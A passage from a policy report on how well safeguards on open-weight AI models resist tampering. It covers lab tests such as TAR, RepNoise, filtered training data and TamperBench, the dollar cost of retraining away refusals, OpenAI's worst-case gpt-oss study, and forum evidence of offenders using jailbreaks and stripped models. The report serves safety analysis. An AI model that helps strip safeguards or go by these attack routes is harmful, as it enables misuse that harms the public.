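| OxyContin | Generic oxycodone or heroin | About the same for generic pills, much worse for heroin | Misuse was still lower four years later |
| Denuvo | Buying the game, waiting or pirating another one | None to the publisher if the player buys | Until the first crack |
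| Chip cards | Copied stripes used abroad, or online fraud | Similar losses | Years, for payments at a chip reader |
| Attack-for-hire sites | Another site | The same | About 6 to 13 weeks for broad action |

Of these cases, copy-protected games are the most similar to open models. In both, people can try to break the protection in private, and once one person succeeds, everyone else can use the result. OxyContin users, however, had to defeat the tamper resistance of every pill they misused, so the new pill could keep reducing misuse long after people had learned how to defeat it.

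If open models follow the pattern of games, a safeguard should be judged by how long it takes somebody to post a copy without it. Suppose an equally capable model without safeguards will appear in six months. A safeguard that lasts six months then does almost as much good as a permanent one, and one that lasts three months covers half the period that matters. But the early weeks of protection probably matter less for a model than for a game, because games make most of their money at release, while attackers may need months to learn what they can do with a new model.

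We can learn little from games about what attackers do while the protection holds. OxyContin is a better guide, because many of its users badly wanted the effect and could get it elsewhere. Generic oxycodone, which corresponds to a rival developer's model of similar ability, was already on sale without a barrier when OxyContin was reformulated. The same barrier appears to have done more good where alternatives were scarce, as heroin was in some states.

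Attack-for-hire sites are more like hosted services, or like a website that shares models stripped of their safeguards. If Hugging Face removed such models, other sites would probably take its place within weeks unless many sites removed the models together.

A move to something much worse, like the move from pills to heroin, seems less likely with AI models. Heroin's higher risk of death gave opioid users no reason to choose it, but an attacker usually wants the more capable model, which can also do more harm. The attacker therefore has a reason to use that model even before anyone hardens the alternatives. The main exceptions are attackers who stay with a weaker model because it is familiar or cheap to run. If hardening leads them to look for another model, they may find a more capable one.

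If Powell and Pacula are right, the new pill increased the number of customers for illegal drugs, and suppliers eventually responded with fentanyl, a more dangerous product. Tamper-resistant models could similarly, over time, increase demand for models without safeguards and make them more profitable to build and sell.

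## Laboratory tests: how much safeguards raise the cost of tampering

Several teams have measured how much retraining a safeguard on an open model withstands, which gives a rough measure of the effort tampering takes. These tests don't show how attackers would respond to a safeguard, because the people tampering are researchers, who keep trying for as long as the experiment lasts and have no reason to switch to another model. By contrast, when cars got immobilisers and OxyContin became harder to crush, researchers could see what people did next but knew little about how much harder the barrier had made things for them.

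Many of these tests use WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking that is used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The unprotected model in the best-known 2024 tests got about 70% of the biology questions right. A safeguard has withstood an attack if the score afterwards is still near 25%, and has failed if the score is back near 70%.

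### A claim of 5,000 steps

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, a method for building what they described as the first safeguards for language models that strongly resist many kinds of tampering. TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model until they stop working. Older ways of suppressing knowledge had lowered the biology score, but attacks raised the scores of two such models back to averages of 57% and 60%. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 28 attacks and reported that it withstood attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

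Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of those attacks with the original code. They ran each attack five times, and the results varied by chance. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third brought the score back to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new results, but for every attack, the best of the five runs reached more than 60%, close to the score of the unprotected model.

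Qi and colleagues got a similar result with a safeguard called RepNoise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on 10,000 harmful examples. Qi's team repeated the test, and in two versions of it, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as one without RepNoise.

An attack that works only some of the time costs more because the attacker has to repeat it. If one run in five succeeds, the attacker pays for five runs on average. Qi and colleagues wanted to know whether any attack could succeed, and they accept that safeguards like these may still raise attackers' average costs. That average matters when each attacker has to tamper alone, but once somebody publishes an altered copy, the cost of the cheapest successful attack matters instead.

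TAR also badly damaged the model it protected. The share of problems the model solved fell from 74% to 5% in school mathematics and from 55% to 21% in programming. The model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and became more willing to help with harmful requests outside the protected subject. Few people would download a model in this state, so the test is weak evidence of how much harder TAR would make it to tamper with a model people want to use.

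### Models that never learned the subject

O'Brien and colleagues achieved much greater resistance to tampering in 2025 by filtering weapons-related biology out of the training text. They took their keywords from 24,453 documents on those topics and treated any text containing two or more of the keywords as suspect. The strictest version of the filter discarded all suspect text, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The milder version added a classifier in the final stage and discarded about 5% of the documents there.

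The team trained small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models were weaker than other open models of their size because the team stopped training once the unfiltered version got half of WMDP's biology questions right.

Some of those questions were easy to guess. Picking the longest answer every time gets 46% of them right. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also added a second test that hides the choices.

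The filtered models still resisted at the end of the longest attacks, which ran for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, so the safeguard might withstand more. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' knowledge of other subjects. Its effect also lasted through retraining on harmless text, which businesses often do to adapt a model to their own work. A competing safeguard that the team added after training quickly stopped working under the same retraining.

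To measure how well the filtered models could use information supplied with a question, the team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding the competing safeguard made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied text.

How much this failure matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right text can read it themselves, so the model may add little. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers online, and the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of whether a large model with a search tool is less useful when it hasn't learned the subject. Such a model might be much less useful to a novice who doesn't know what to look for,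 but almost as useful to a trained biologist.

The 10,000-step figure also needs outside confirmation, as the history of TAR shows. It is far above the several hundred steps that outside testers had confirmed when Casper and colleagues reviewed the field. Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers, so the lower figure doesn't come from rivals. O'Brien and colleagues expect other attacks to recover more than theirs did. Multiple-choice questions test only whether a model knows facts, and somebody planning an attack would need more than that.

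### Twenty-one models that all gave way

The broadest test so far, *TamperBench*, looks at refusals. It comes from the University of Waterloo, the research group FAR.AI and elsewhere, and covers 21 open models and nine kinds of tampering. Sixteen were ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The other five were versions of a single Llama model that researchers had hardened in different ways.

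The team scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). For each model and each kind of tampering, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. A result counted only if the model retained at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a model that complies with every request but can no longer give competent answers is of little use to an attacker.

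All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack. The unhardened Llama model reached 0.88, and four of its five hardened versions did about as badly. The TAR version reached 0.76, but its general knowledge score had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

The team then applied seven hardening methods to three models, and none withstood attack. Two methods cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, lower than many useless models would score, yet the models still gave harmful answers after an attack. The results were better against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. One method, after the team adjusted its settings, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Hardening may therefore protect against accidents and half-hearted attempts, but it does almost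 nothing against a serious attack.

None of the 21 models had more than about 8 billion parameters, and leading open models are many times larger, although the University of Waterloo's announcement of the results, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, calls all 21 "leading". The team also ran a few attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. These models reached 0.86 and 0.93 after retraining on just 64 examples, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model's refusals. *TamperBench* did not test models with filtered training data, so its results don't contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues.

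*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open models, two of them with special safeguards, and found that a model can resist retraining but still be vulnerable to cheaper methods.

Most tests compare a model before and after an attack. *TamperTest*, a testing framework presented in 2026, instead tracks the model throughout the retraining, which could show how much ability an attacker recovers for each extra dollar. An attacker who wants to write scam letters might be satisfied long before the model had fully recovered.

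### What the steps cost

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on safeguards against biological misuse, puts the cost of the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment at about $200. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours, so the estimate implies a price of nearly $6 per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the attack would cost $68, which fits Casper and colleagues' estimate of "tens of dollars" for thousands of steps. In this experiment, 1,000 steps took well over an hour, so Casper and colleagues' suggestion that such an attack may take only minutes seems optimistic here.

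At two cents a step, the results so far convert to roughly the following costs. The figures are for models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters and ignore differences in step size.

| Safeguard | Steps withstood | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | A few | Less than $1 |
| Best result confirmed by outside testers | Several hundred | About $6 for 300 steps |
| TAR, as its developers reported | 5,000 | $100 |
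| Filtered training data | At least 10,000 | At least $200 |

Resistance grows more than a thousandfold from the first row to the last, which is impressive research progress. But the cost of tampering rises only from small change to the price of a cheap phone.

Larger models cost more to retrain, because the computing needed for each token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. Nobody has published measurements of how the number of steps changes with size, according to the essay, which therefore uses a formula with an unknown exponent:

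cost = cost at 7 billion parameters × (parameters ÷ 7 billion)^k

Scaling up from $200, tampering with a 700-billion-parameter model would cost $20,000 if k is 1, meaning that the larger model needs the same number of steps. It would cost $2,000 if k is 0.5 and $2 million if k is 2. This range is so wide that the $200 figure is little help in estimating the cost for the models that would worry people most. According to the essay, k is probably below 1 for many safeguards, because larger models learn from fewer examples and are better at working out missing knowledge from related subjects.

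Other industries rate protection more informatively. Qi and colleagues mention that a safe rated "TL-15" can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. That rating specifies the attacker's skill, equipment and time, which a count of training steps or a computing bill does not.

### What the bill leaves out

Training data may cost far more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on a ready-made collection of text. Judging by the cost of creating WMDP, they think assembling good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. If so, the data would cost at least fifty times as much as the computing. This applies mainly to models that lack knowledge of a subject. A model that has the knowledge but refuses to share it can be retrained with very little data, as the *TamperBench* tests showed with 64 examples.

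The monetary cost also leaves out skill, and extra training steps do little to raise the skill required. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, software and expertise to run thousands more. Having to learn how to retrain a model at all may deter many novices, but a safeguard that withstands 10,000 steps is hardly more daunting than one that withstands 100, because the attacker mostly has to leave the computer running for longer.

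AI agents are lowering even that first hurdle. The essay argues that if an attacker has a capable model to do the engineering, tamper resistance adds little beyond a financial cost. None of the tests measured how much a novice could achieve with such an agent. The agent might come from another developer and have its own safeguards, but a developer can't easily refuse requests for help retraining a model, because thousands of businesses make them for ordinary work.

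Failed attempts also add to the cost. *TamperBench* tried 40 settings for each attack. An attacker who had to do the same would pay $240 at $6 a run, or $8,000 at $200 a run. A later attacker who knew which settings had worked would pay for only one run.

Finally, careless tampering can ruin a model. When *TamperBench* looked for the most harmful answers without requiring the model to stay capable, one attack reduced a Qwen model's general knowledge score from 59% to 18%. The model would then comply with almost any request, but most of its answers would be bad. An attacker writing scam letters would notice the poor quality at once, but a novice asking about biology might not.

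Lost quality can matter more than the computing bill. The fraud gang in the earlier example would pay up to $3,050 for a tampered model that succeeded 50% of the time. If tampering cut the model's success rate to 40%, the gang would pay at most $1,050. Its expected profit would fall by $2,000, ten times the $200 it spent on tampering. A safeguard that makes tampered models unreliable could therefore deter more people than one that makes tampering slower. So far, though, the safeguards that damage models most have done so before any tampering takes place, making the models worse for everyone.

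### A worst-case version of gpt-oss

Even if we know accurately what tampering costs, we can't predict much about attackers' choices unless we know what else they could use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, these OpenAI researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could, then compared the result with other models.

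OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not train a similar model from scratch. It used its best training methods to build one version of the model for biology, which could search the web, and another for hacking. It kept both private.

For comparison they used o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

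| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
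| Four biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |

Tampering made a big difference compared with the model that OpenAI released. On the long answers about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to reply, while the worst-case version beat human experts. But it made little difference compared with what an attacker could already download. If gpt-oss had been impossible to tamper with, an attacker interested in biology could have used one of the other open models and usually lost a few points at most. (Nobody knows how many points on such a test correspond to a real change in the chance of causing harm.)

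The million-dollar budget bought surprisingly little improvement. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of the web browser. The hacking version was hardly better than the original, and none of the other techniques the team tried added more than four percentage points. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. These results suggest that, at least in biology, a much poorer attacker could have gained much of the added dangerous capability by removing refusals and connecting the model to a search tool.

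The comparison has biases in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools, so those models could be more dangerous than they appeared, and gpt-oss's real lead even smaller. The comparison with o3 is biased the other way, because the team used a version without refusals for the biology tests, assuming that attackers could get around the public version's safeguards. Some attackers would fail, and OpenAI would catch others, so o3 is a worse alternative for them than its scores suggest. Many of the scores also have margins of error of several points.

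OpenAI was judging its own product, although outsiders had some influence. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations about the study and reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of them and at least partly addressed the six most urgent. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that a comparison with existing models rests on "a moving target", and that developers alone decide whether to release a model.

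The study also raises doubts about filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. After the team removed its refusals, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology text OpenAI had not halved. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend on how developers do it. O'Brien and colleagues discarded everything suspect in their strictest version, while OpenAI kept about half the material in some collections and has published few details. A safeguard that works in a small research model may therefore do much less in a commercial one, because commercial developers are reluctant to discard useful scientific text.

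OpenAI's study dates from August 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had published such a test before release. Later comparisons have mostly tested models as released, without tampering. For example, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a 2026 evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit, which found the open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, so an attacker would not have needed to tamper with it. A worst-case comparison of a new open model well ahead of the rest could give quite different results from the gpt-oss test, but nobody has published one.

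### Small increases that add up

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, but like the *International AI Safety Report*, they warned that small increases can add up over a series of releases.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with the best open model. Ten developers then release models one after another, and each model raises that chance by two percentage points. If a rule lets each release add up to three points, all ten models pass, and the attacker ends up with a 30% chance.

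The usual reply is that blocking any one of these models would prevent very little. A developer who held back the fifth model would reduce risk by two points, and only until the sixth was released. Meanwhile, researchers, businesses and people defending computer systems would go without a useful model.

This reply is right about a single release if the other developers would have gone ahead anyway, but they may not have. If each developer uses the latest release as its baseline, the fifth model makes the sixth look acceptable. In the example, a sixth model released without the fifth would add four points and break the rule. Each release can therefore add more risk than the comparison shows, because it makes a riskier model easier for the next developer to justify.

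The same is true of safeguards. If one of the ten developers made its model impossible to tamper with, attackers would use the previous model and lose two points. If all ten did so, attackers would stay at 10%. A test like OpenAI's would show almost no benefit from hardening any one model, even though hardening all of them would prevent most of the harm. Developers therefore have a better reason to agree on a standard than to pay for an expensive safeguard alone.

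*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing each model with the alternatives, but also reviewing from time to time whether the accumulated gains call for a different threshold. It also sets fixed limits beyond which a developer should not release a model, however similar it is to its rivals. OpenAI likewise compares its models with both competitors and a fixed level of danger, and judged that the worst-case gpt-oss was below that level.

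In the example, a fixed limit of 20% would stop the series after the fifth model. The limit would work only if nearly all developers capable of building such models respected it, because once one released a model beyond the limit, the others' restraint would protect very few people. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, so at least one major open-weight developer has endorsed the idea in writing. But the framework is voluntary, and Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in most of their tests.

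## Observed misuse: which models attackers use

Most attackers whose choice of AI model is on record used a hosted model such as ChatGPT. Few are known to have tampered with an open model, even though the computing needed to remove ordinary refusal training can cost less than a dollar. But the record is skewed toward hosted models, because companies can see how people use them, while nobody sees what people do with a model on their own computer.

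No source measures what share of attackers uses each route. The evidence comes from posts on criminal forums, terrorism cases, counts of available models, and two episodes involving image generators.

### Thousands of stripped models

In July 2026, Stokel-Walker reported 6,500 stripped models on Hugging Face, which shows how easy such models are to find. The count doesn't measure how many criminals use them, because it relies on labels such as "uncensored", and a download doesn't reveal what the person wanted the model for.

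*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier set of models more closely. Starting with 1,218 models known to be uncensored, the team traced how 17,104 models on Hugging Face descended from one another and from particular training sets, then used software to infer which lacked safeguards. The software flagged 11,598. The team checked 84 of these at random, and all were uncensored.

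About three-quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed versions of other models, which volunteers make so people can run them on cheaper computers. That leaves about 2,950. The count also includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral released without safeguards.

The developers' own descriptions suggest what the models are for. A model can appear in more than one row.

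| Advertised use | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored content in general | 5,056 | 44% |
| Erotic or other adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult stories | 2,369 | 20% |
| Unrestricted programming | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive hacking | 413 | 4% |

These descriptions are an imperfect guide to how people use the models, since someone may use a model advertised for role-play to write scam letters, and security firms have lawful reasons to want a hacking model. But they suggest that demand for models with their safeguards removed comes mainly from people who want sexual content or dislike refusals.

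The pattern is similar among businesses that use these models. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, including 37 that offered adult role-play and 10 that offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most of the 52 also let customers choose a model with safeguards. One role-play service, Muah.AI, reserves stronger models such as GPT-4 for subscribers who pay more, so it evidently expects some customers to value ability over a complete lack of restrictions.

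Removing individual models from Hugging Face has had little visible effect on supply. In early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. A month later, according to Stokel-Walker, the uploader still had several stripped models there, including another version of GLM-5.3. A broader clean-up would miss many copies, because a third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found had spread to other hosting sites.

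Customers can now also rent a model with its safeguards already removed. A start-up called Abliteration launched one at the end of August 2026, built from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released earlier that month, according to Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). By October the company was offering a cheaper version, according to Wright's *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (2026). Renters don't have to do the tampering themselves or supply the expensive hardware that the largest open models require.

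Abliteration says its model is for work such as security testing, and that the model won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. It is not known how many of its customers are criminals. Unlike someone who publishes a model stripped of its safeguards, the company can refuse a customer.

### What offenders say on forums

Posts on criminal forums show offenders' choices more directly. For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) worked with Flare Systems, which collects posts from such forums. A search for discussions of malicious AI use between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads. The researchers kept 163 threads from 21 forums and excluded those about pornographic images, automated cryptocurrency trading and long lists of free tools.

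Sixty-one of the threads discussed legal AI tools. ChatGPT came up in 32 of them, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12 and Grok in 11. About two-thirds of the mentions of the nine most discussed tools were of ones that people mainly use through the developer's own service, and the other third were of models that anyone can download. Probably less than a third of offenders ran a model themselves, because DeepSeek is also available as a hosted service and talking about a model is easier than using it.

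In fifty threads, forum members discussed tools made for criminals. They mentioned 27 products, but only WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkGPT came up more than three times. It is often unclear what these products are. Some run on an open model, while forum members dismissed others as ChatGPT with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. A buyer may therefore believe they are paying for a purpose-built criminal model when they are using a hosted one through a middleman.

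Forum members liked open models because they refuse less and let users avoid monitoring, but complained that they were slow and weak on home computers. One member wrote that running a model locally would never give "even 1% of the speed, power and depth" of a commercial one. These posts date from the first half of 2025. Open models have since become much better, so the complaint about quality may be less true now.

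A few posts mention prices. One seller offered accounts with Google's most expensive AI subscription, which cost $250 a month, for $80 each. Another member offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up a model that didn't run on somebody else's website, to use for "non-legal questions". At that rate, an afternoon of help would cost more than the computing for most of the attacks in the laboratory tests. These are single offers, and nobody knows whether anyone accepted them, but they suggest that skill can be a bigger expense than computing for an attacker who has to buy it.

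Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, gathered a much larger collection of 97,895 threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and closely read about 3,200 of them. They later added a smaller sample that ran to July 2026.

Users of these forums showed a lot of interest in criminal AI tools but posted very few reports of success with them. In most posts about the tools, they asked for free access or speculated about the future. The sellers of one tool eventually told a forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get similar results without it. Discussion of such tools declined after early 2024, and offenders mostly turned to jailbreaking mainstream models.

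From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Discussion then moved towards open models that people could run offline. Jailbreaks keep working on these models because the developer can't update them. Hughes and colleagues describe the models as slower and generally far less useful.

This is one of the few observed cases of offenders switching models because a safeguard improved. They moved towards open models, so the case doesn't show what they would do if open models became harder to misuse. But it suggests that they will accept a worse model when the better one becomes too much trouble, and that they lose something by switching. It also means that a stronger safeguard on hosted models can increase demand for models stripped of their safeguards.

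Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to hold back large-scale misuse by beginners. The complaints support this, but the study has no count of people who gave up. Forum members had other reasons to lose interest. Beginners found that AI-written code often failed and that they couldn't fix it. Many preferred ready-made hacking scripts, an alternative to tampered models that was already cheap and plentiful.

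In 2026, offenders began to use Claude widely for programming, as legitimate businesses did. Most of this work was ordinary, such as building websites and software for illegal businesses. A hosted model is unlikely to refuse such requests, so the offender has no reason to tamper with an open one.

### How rarely offenders seem to tamper

None of these studies separately counts misuse of hosted models, ready-made stripped models and models the offender tampered with. Lin and colleagues came closest to such a count when they searched three criminal forums for the names of uncensored models. They found 32 relevant listings among the 16,106 they collected. Twenty promoted applications that ran on such models. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative, generally starting from an uncensored model that someone else had published.

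Even the do-it-yourself users could mostly skip the tampering. The theory predicts this when one person's work serves everyone, but 32 listings are too few to give reliable shares. The search also started from the names of uncensored models, so it couldn't find anyone who had altered a model privately without naming it.

AI companies' reports on misuse can't fill this gap, because each company sees only its own service. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its models to run parts of an espionage campaign. Such a group could surely have obtained an open model stripped of its safeguards, so its choice suggests that the hosted model's quality or convenience outweighed the risk of detection. According to Dupont and colleagues, the AI's false statements hindered the hackers. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that points to a high failure rate, and warn that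 companies generally don't publish the data behind such reports.

### Terrorists and the tools already on their phones

In a 2026 pilot, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested how readily AI models help with terrorism by sending nearly 2,500 requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each request was a single question with no follow-up. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. Two models whose safeguards third parties had removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

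The stripped models were clearly more willing to help, but an attacker may not need them. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. But the models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, so an attacker who wants that kind of help has more reason to look for a stripped model than someone who wants help with planning or avoiding detection.

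Tech Against Terrorism has since tested more than 130 systems, and 60% failed, according to *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026). The 60% is a share of systems, while the pilot's 32% is a share of individual answers, so comparing them doesn't show that models became less safe.

These tests measure what models will do, but not which ones terrorists choose. For that, the organisation keeps a tracker of public cases in which AI helped with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it contained more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to an announcement carried by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress. A link to a death doesn't mean that the attack would have failed without AI.

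Several of these attackers or suspects used ChatGPT:

- A group aligned with al-Qaeda used it to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025, according to Tech Against Terrorism's findings in McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*.
- A 17-year-old in the Sarthe region of France used it to look for information on explosives, as OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025) records.
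- A man in Paris allegedly used it while planning to attack the Louvre and members of the Jewish community. He denied planning an attack and said he was only curious, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*.

GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists five more cases from 2025, including the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and a stabbing at a school in Finland. Police don't always name the tool. According to ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb*, police referred only to "artificial intelligence" after arresting a teenager in Montreal over a suspected plan to attack a school.

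Terrorism researchers disagree about whether attackers like these will move to stripped open models. Sceptics argue that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to use, and seldom adopt the most advanced technology. The Provisional IRA, for example, used a Swiss timer made to remind drivers when their parking would expire. They think AI mostly speeds up work that terrorists could already do with a search engine.

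Tech Against Terrorism accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that an open model stripped of its safeguards is itself cheap, adaptable and simple to use. Such a model also runs without an account, a conversation log or a company that could report the user.

The argument is strongest for small models, which a lone attacker can run on an ordinary laptop, but these are also the least capable. ChatGPT needs no setup and works on a phone. The known cases fit the sceptics' view better, since the attackers used a familiar tool despite the risk that its provider would notice. Attackers' choice of tool could change if publicity about arrests makes that risk more obvious, or if hosted models refuse more reliably.

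Organised groups may also behave differently from lone attackers. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has made AI part of its fighting and daily operations. A group that can share the work of setting up a model and expects to use it for years has more to gain than a lone attacker does from a model that nobody else controls.

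### What the record leaves out

Hosted models would dominate the record even if attackers used hosted and open models equally. Suppose 1,000 offenders misuse hosted models and another 1,000 misuse open models on their own computers. If 5% of the first group and 0.5% of the second are detected, the record will contain 50 hosted-model cases and five open-model cases. Hosted models would then account for 91% of known cases but only half of the misuse.

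Detection rates are unknown, but investigators usually find a private model only if they already suspect its owner. Cautious and skilled offenders, whom the police are least likely to catch, are also more likely to choose a private model.

Forums have other biases. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, which leaves out closed groups and people who talk only in private. Dupont and colleagues included some invitation-only forums, but they warn that offenders may keep their best methods to themselves and that some posts come from undercover security analysts. On the first concern, Hughes and colleagues argue that a method that worked would probably create a market for guides and services, and they found little sign of one. This argument is reasonable for beginners, who need such guides, but weaker for a professional gang that doesn't want to share its advantage.

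People who give up are the hardest to observe, because someone who tries to alter a model, fails and loses interest commits no crime that anyone would record. The forum complaints about failed jailbreaks are rare evidence of such frustration, but they come from people who were still trying. Records of completed misuse therefore understate deterrence, and they can't show how many would-be attackers gave up and how many moved somewhere less visible.

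### Two episodes with image models

Image generators provide the closest thing to a direct test of whether users switch from one AI model to another. Users share many of their altered models publicly, so outsiders can see some of what happens when a developer or website becomes stricter.

In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2 of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The company had filtered adult images out of the training data, so the new model was poor at producing them. Many users complained and kept using version 1.5, which had come out a month earlier and remained available. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory still described version 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit images.

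This looks like substitution towards an older, less restricted model, but the filter wasn't the only change in version 2, which also used a different component to interpret users' requests. Wording that had worked well in version 1.5 often gave worse results, and the names of artists and celebrities had less effect. Add-ons that users had built for the older version didn't work with the new one. Someone with no interest in explicit images could therefore have had good reasons to stay with the older version.

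Stability AI released version 2.1 two weeks later with a looser filter, but many people kept using version 1.5. This suggests that the filter wasn't the only problem, though the looser filter may still have been too strict for those who wanted explicit images. Nobody seems to have measured how many users stayed for each reason. The episode shows that a safeguard on a new model does little while people prefer the old one and can keep it. It also shows why developers hesitate to filter, since a filter that makes a model less popular can drive away users who never meant any harm.

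The second episode began in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people, under pressure from payment processors. Its users had been using such models to make pornography of women without their consent. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

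Here the models certainly moved within about two months, but it is less clear how many of their users followed. A few determined people could have saved and re-uploaded thousands of files, and casual users who had found the models on Civitai may never have looked for them elsewhere. Calculating a rate of displacement from the 5,000 would also require knowing how many models Civitai had removed. The ban made models harder to find but no harder to alter, so it is better evidence about closing a website than about tamper resistance.

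Hugging Face later removed some of the tools that journalists had pointed out. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that many others remained in June 2026, and that most of the uploaders journalists had identified the year before still had accounts. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reported that the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the site in July 2026, and that seven produced fake nude pictures without any attempt to get around a safeguard. Someone who wants such pictures therefore doesn't need to tamper with a better-protected model.

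The price of fake nudes made to order could show whether safeguards make them harder to produce. In 2023 a forum member was selling them for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues take such services as a sign that many customers couldn't easily make the pictures themselves, and suggest tracking the prices over time. The price should rise if safeguards became harder to get around and customers had no easy substitute. Sellers could charge little if customers could simply use another model, as many could in early 2026, when the Grok image generator produced such pictures with few restrictions.

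## Estimates: what costlier tampering does to each tier of attacker

Records of misuse can't show how many would-be attackers gave up, so estimates of deterrence have to come from models and expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues built the most detailed model, which covers hosted assistants. It treats a safeguard as something that uses up an attacker's time, so the model is fairly easy to adapt to tampering.

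### A model built for hosted assistants

Clymer and colleagues start with a curve that shows how a novice's chance of causing large-scale harm rises with the time spent on the attempt. They combine it with a distribution of how long novices keep trying, since many may stop after a few weeks while a few carry on for months. The yearly risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

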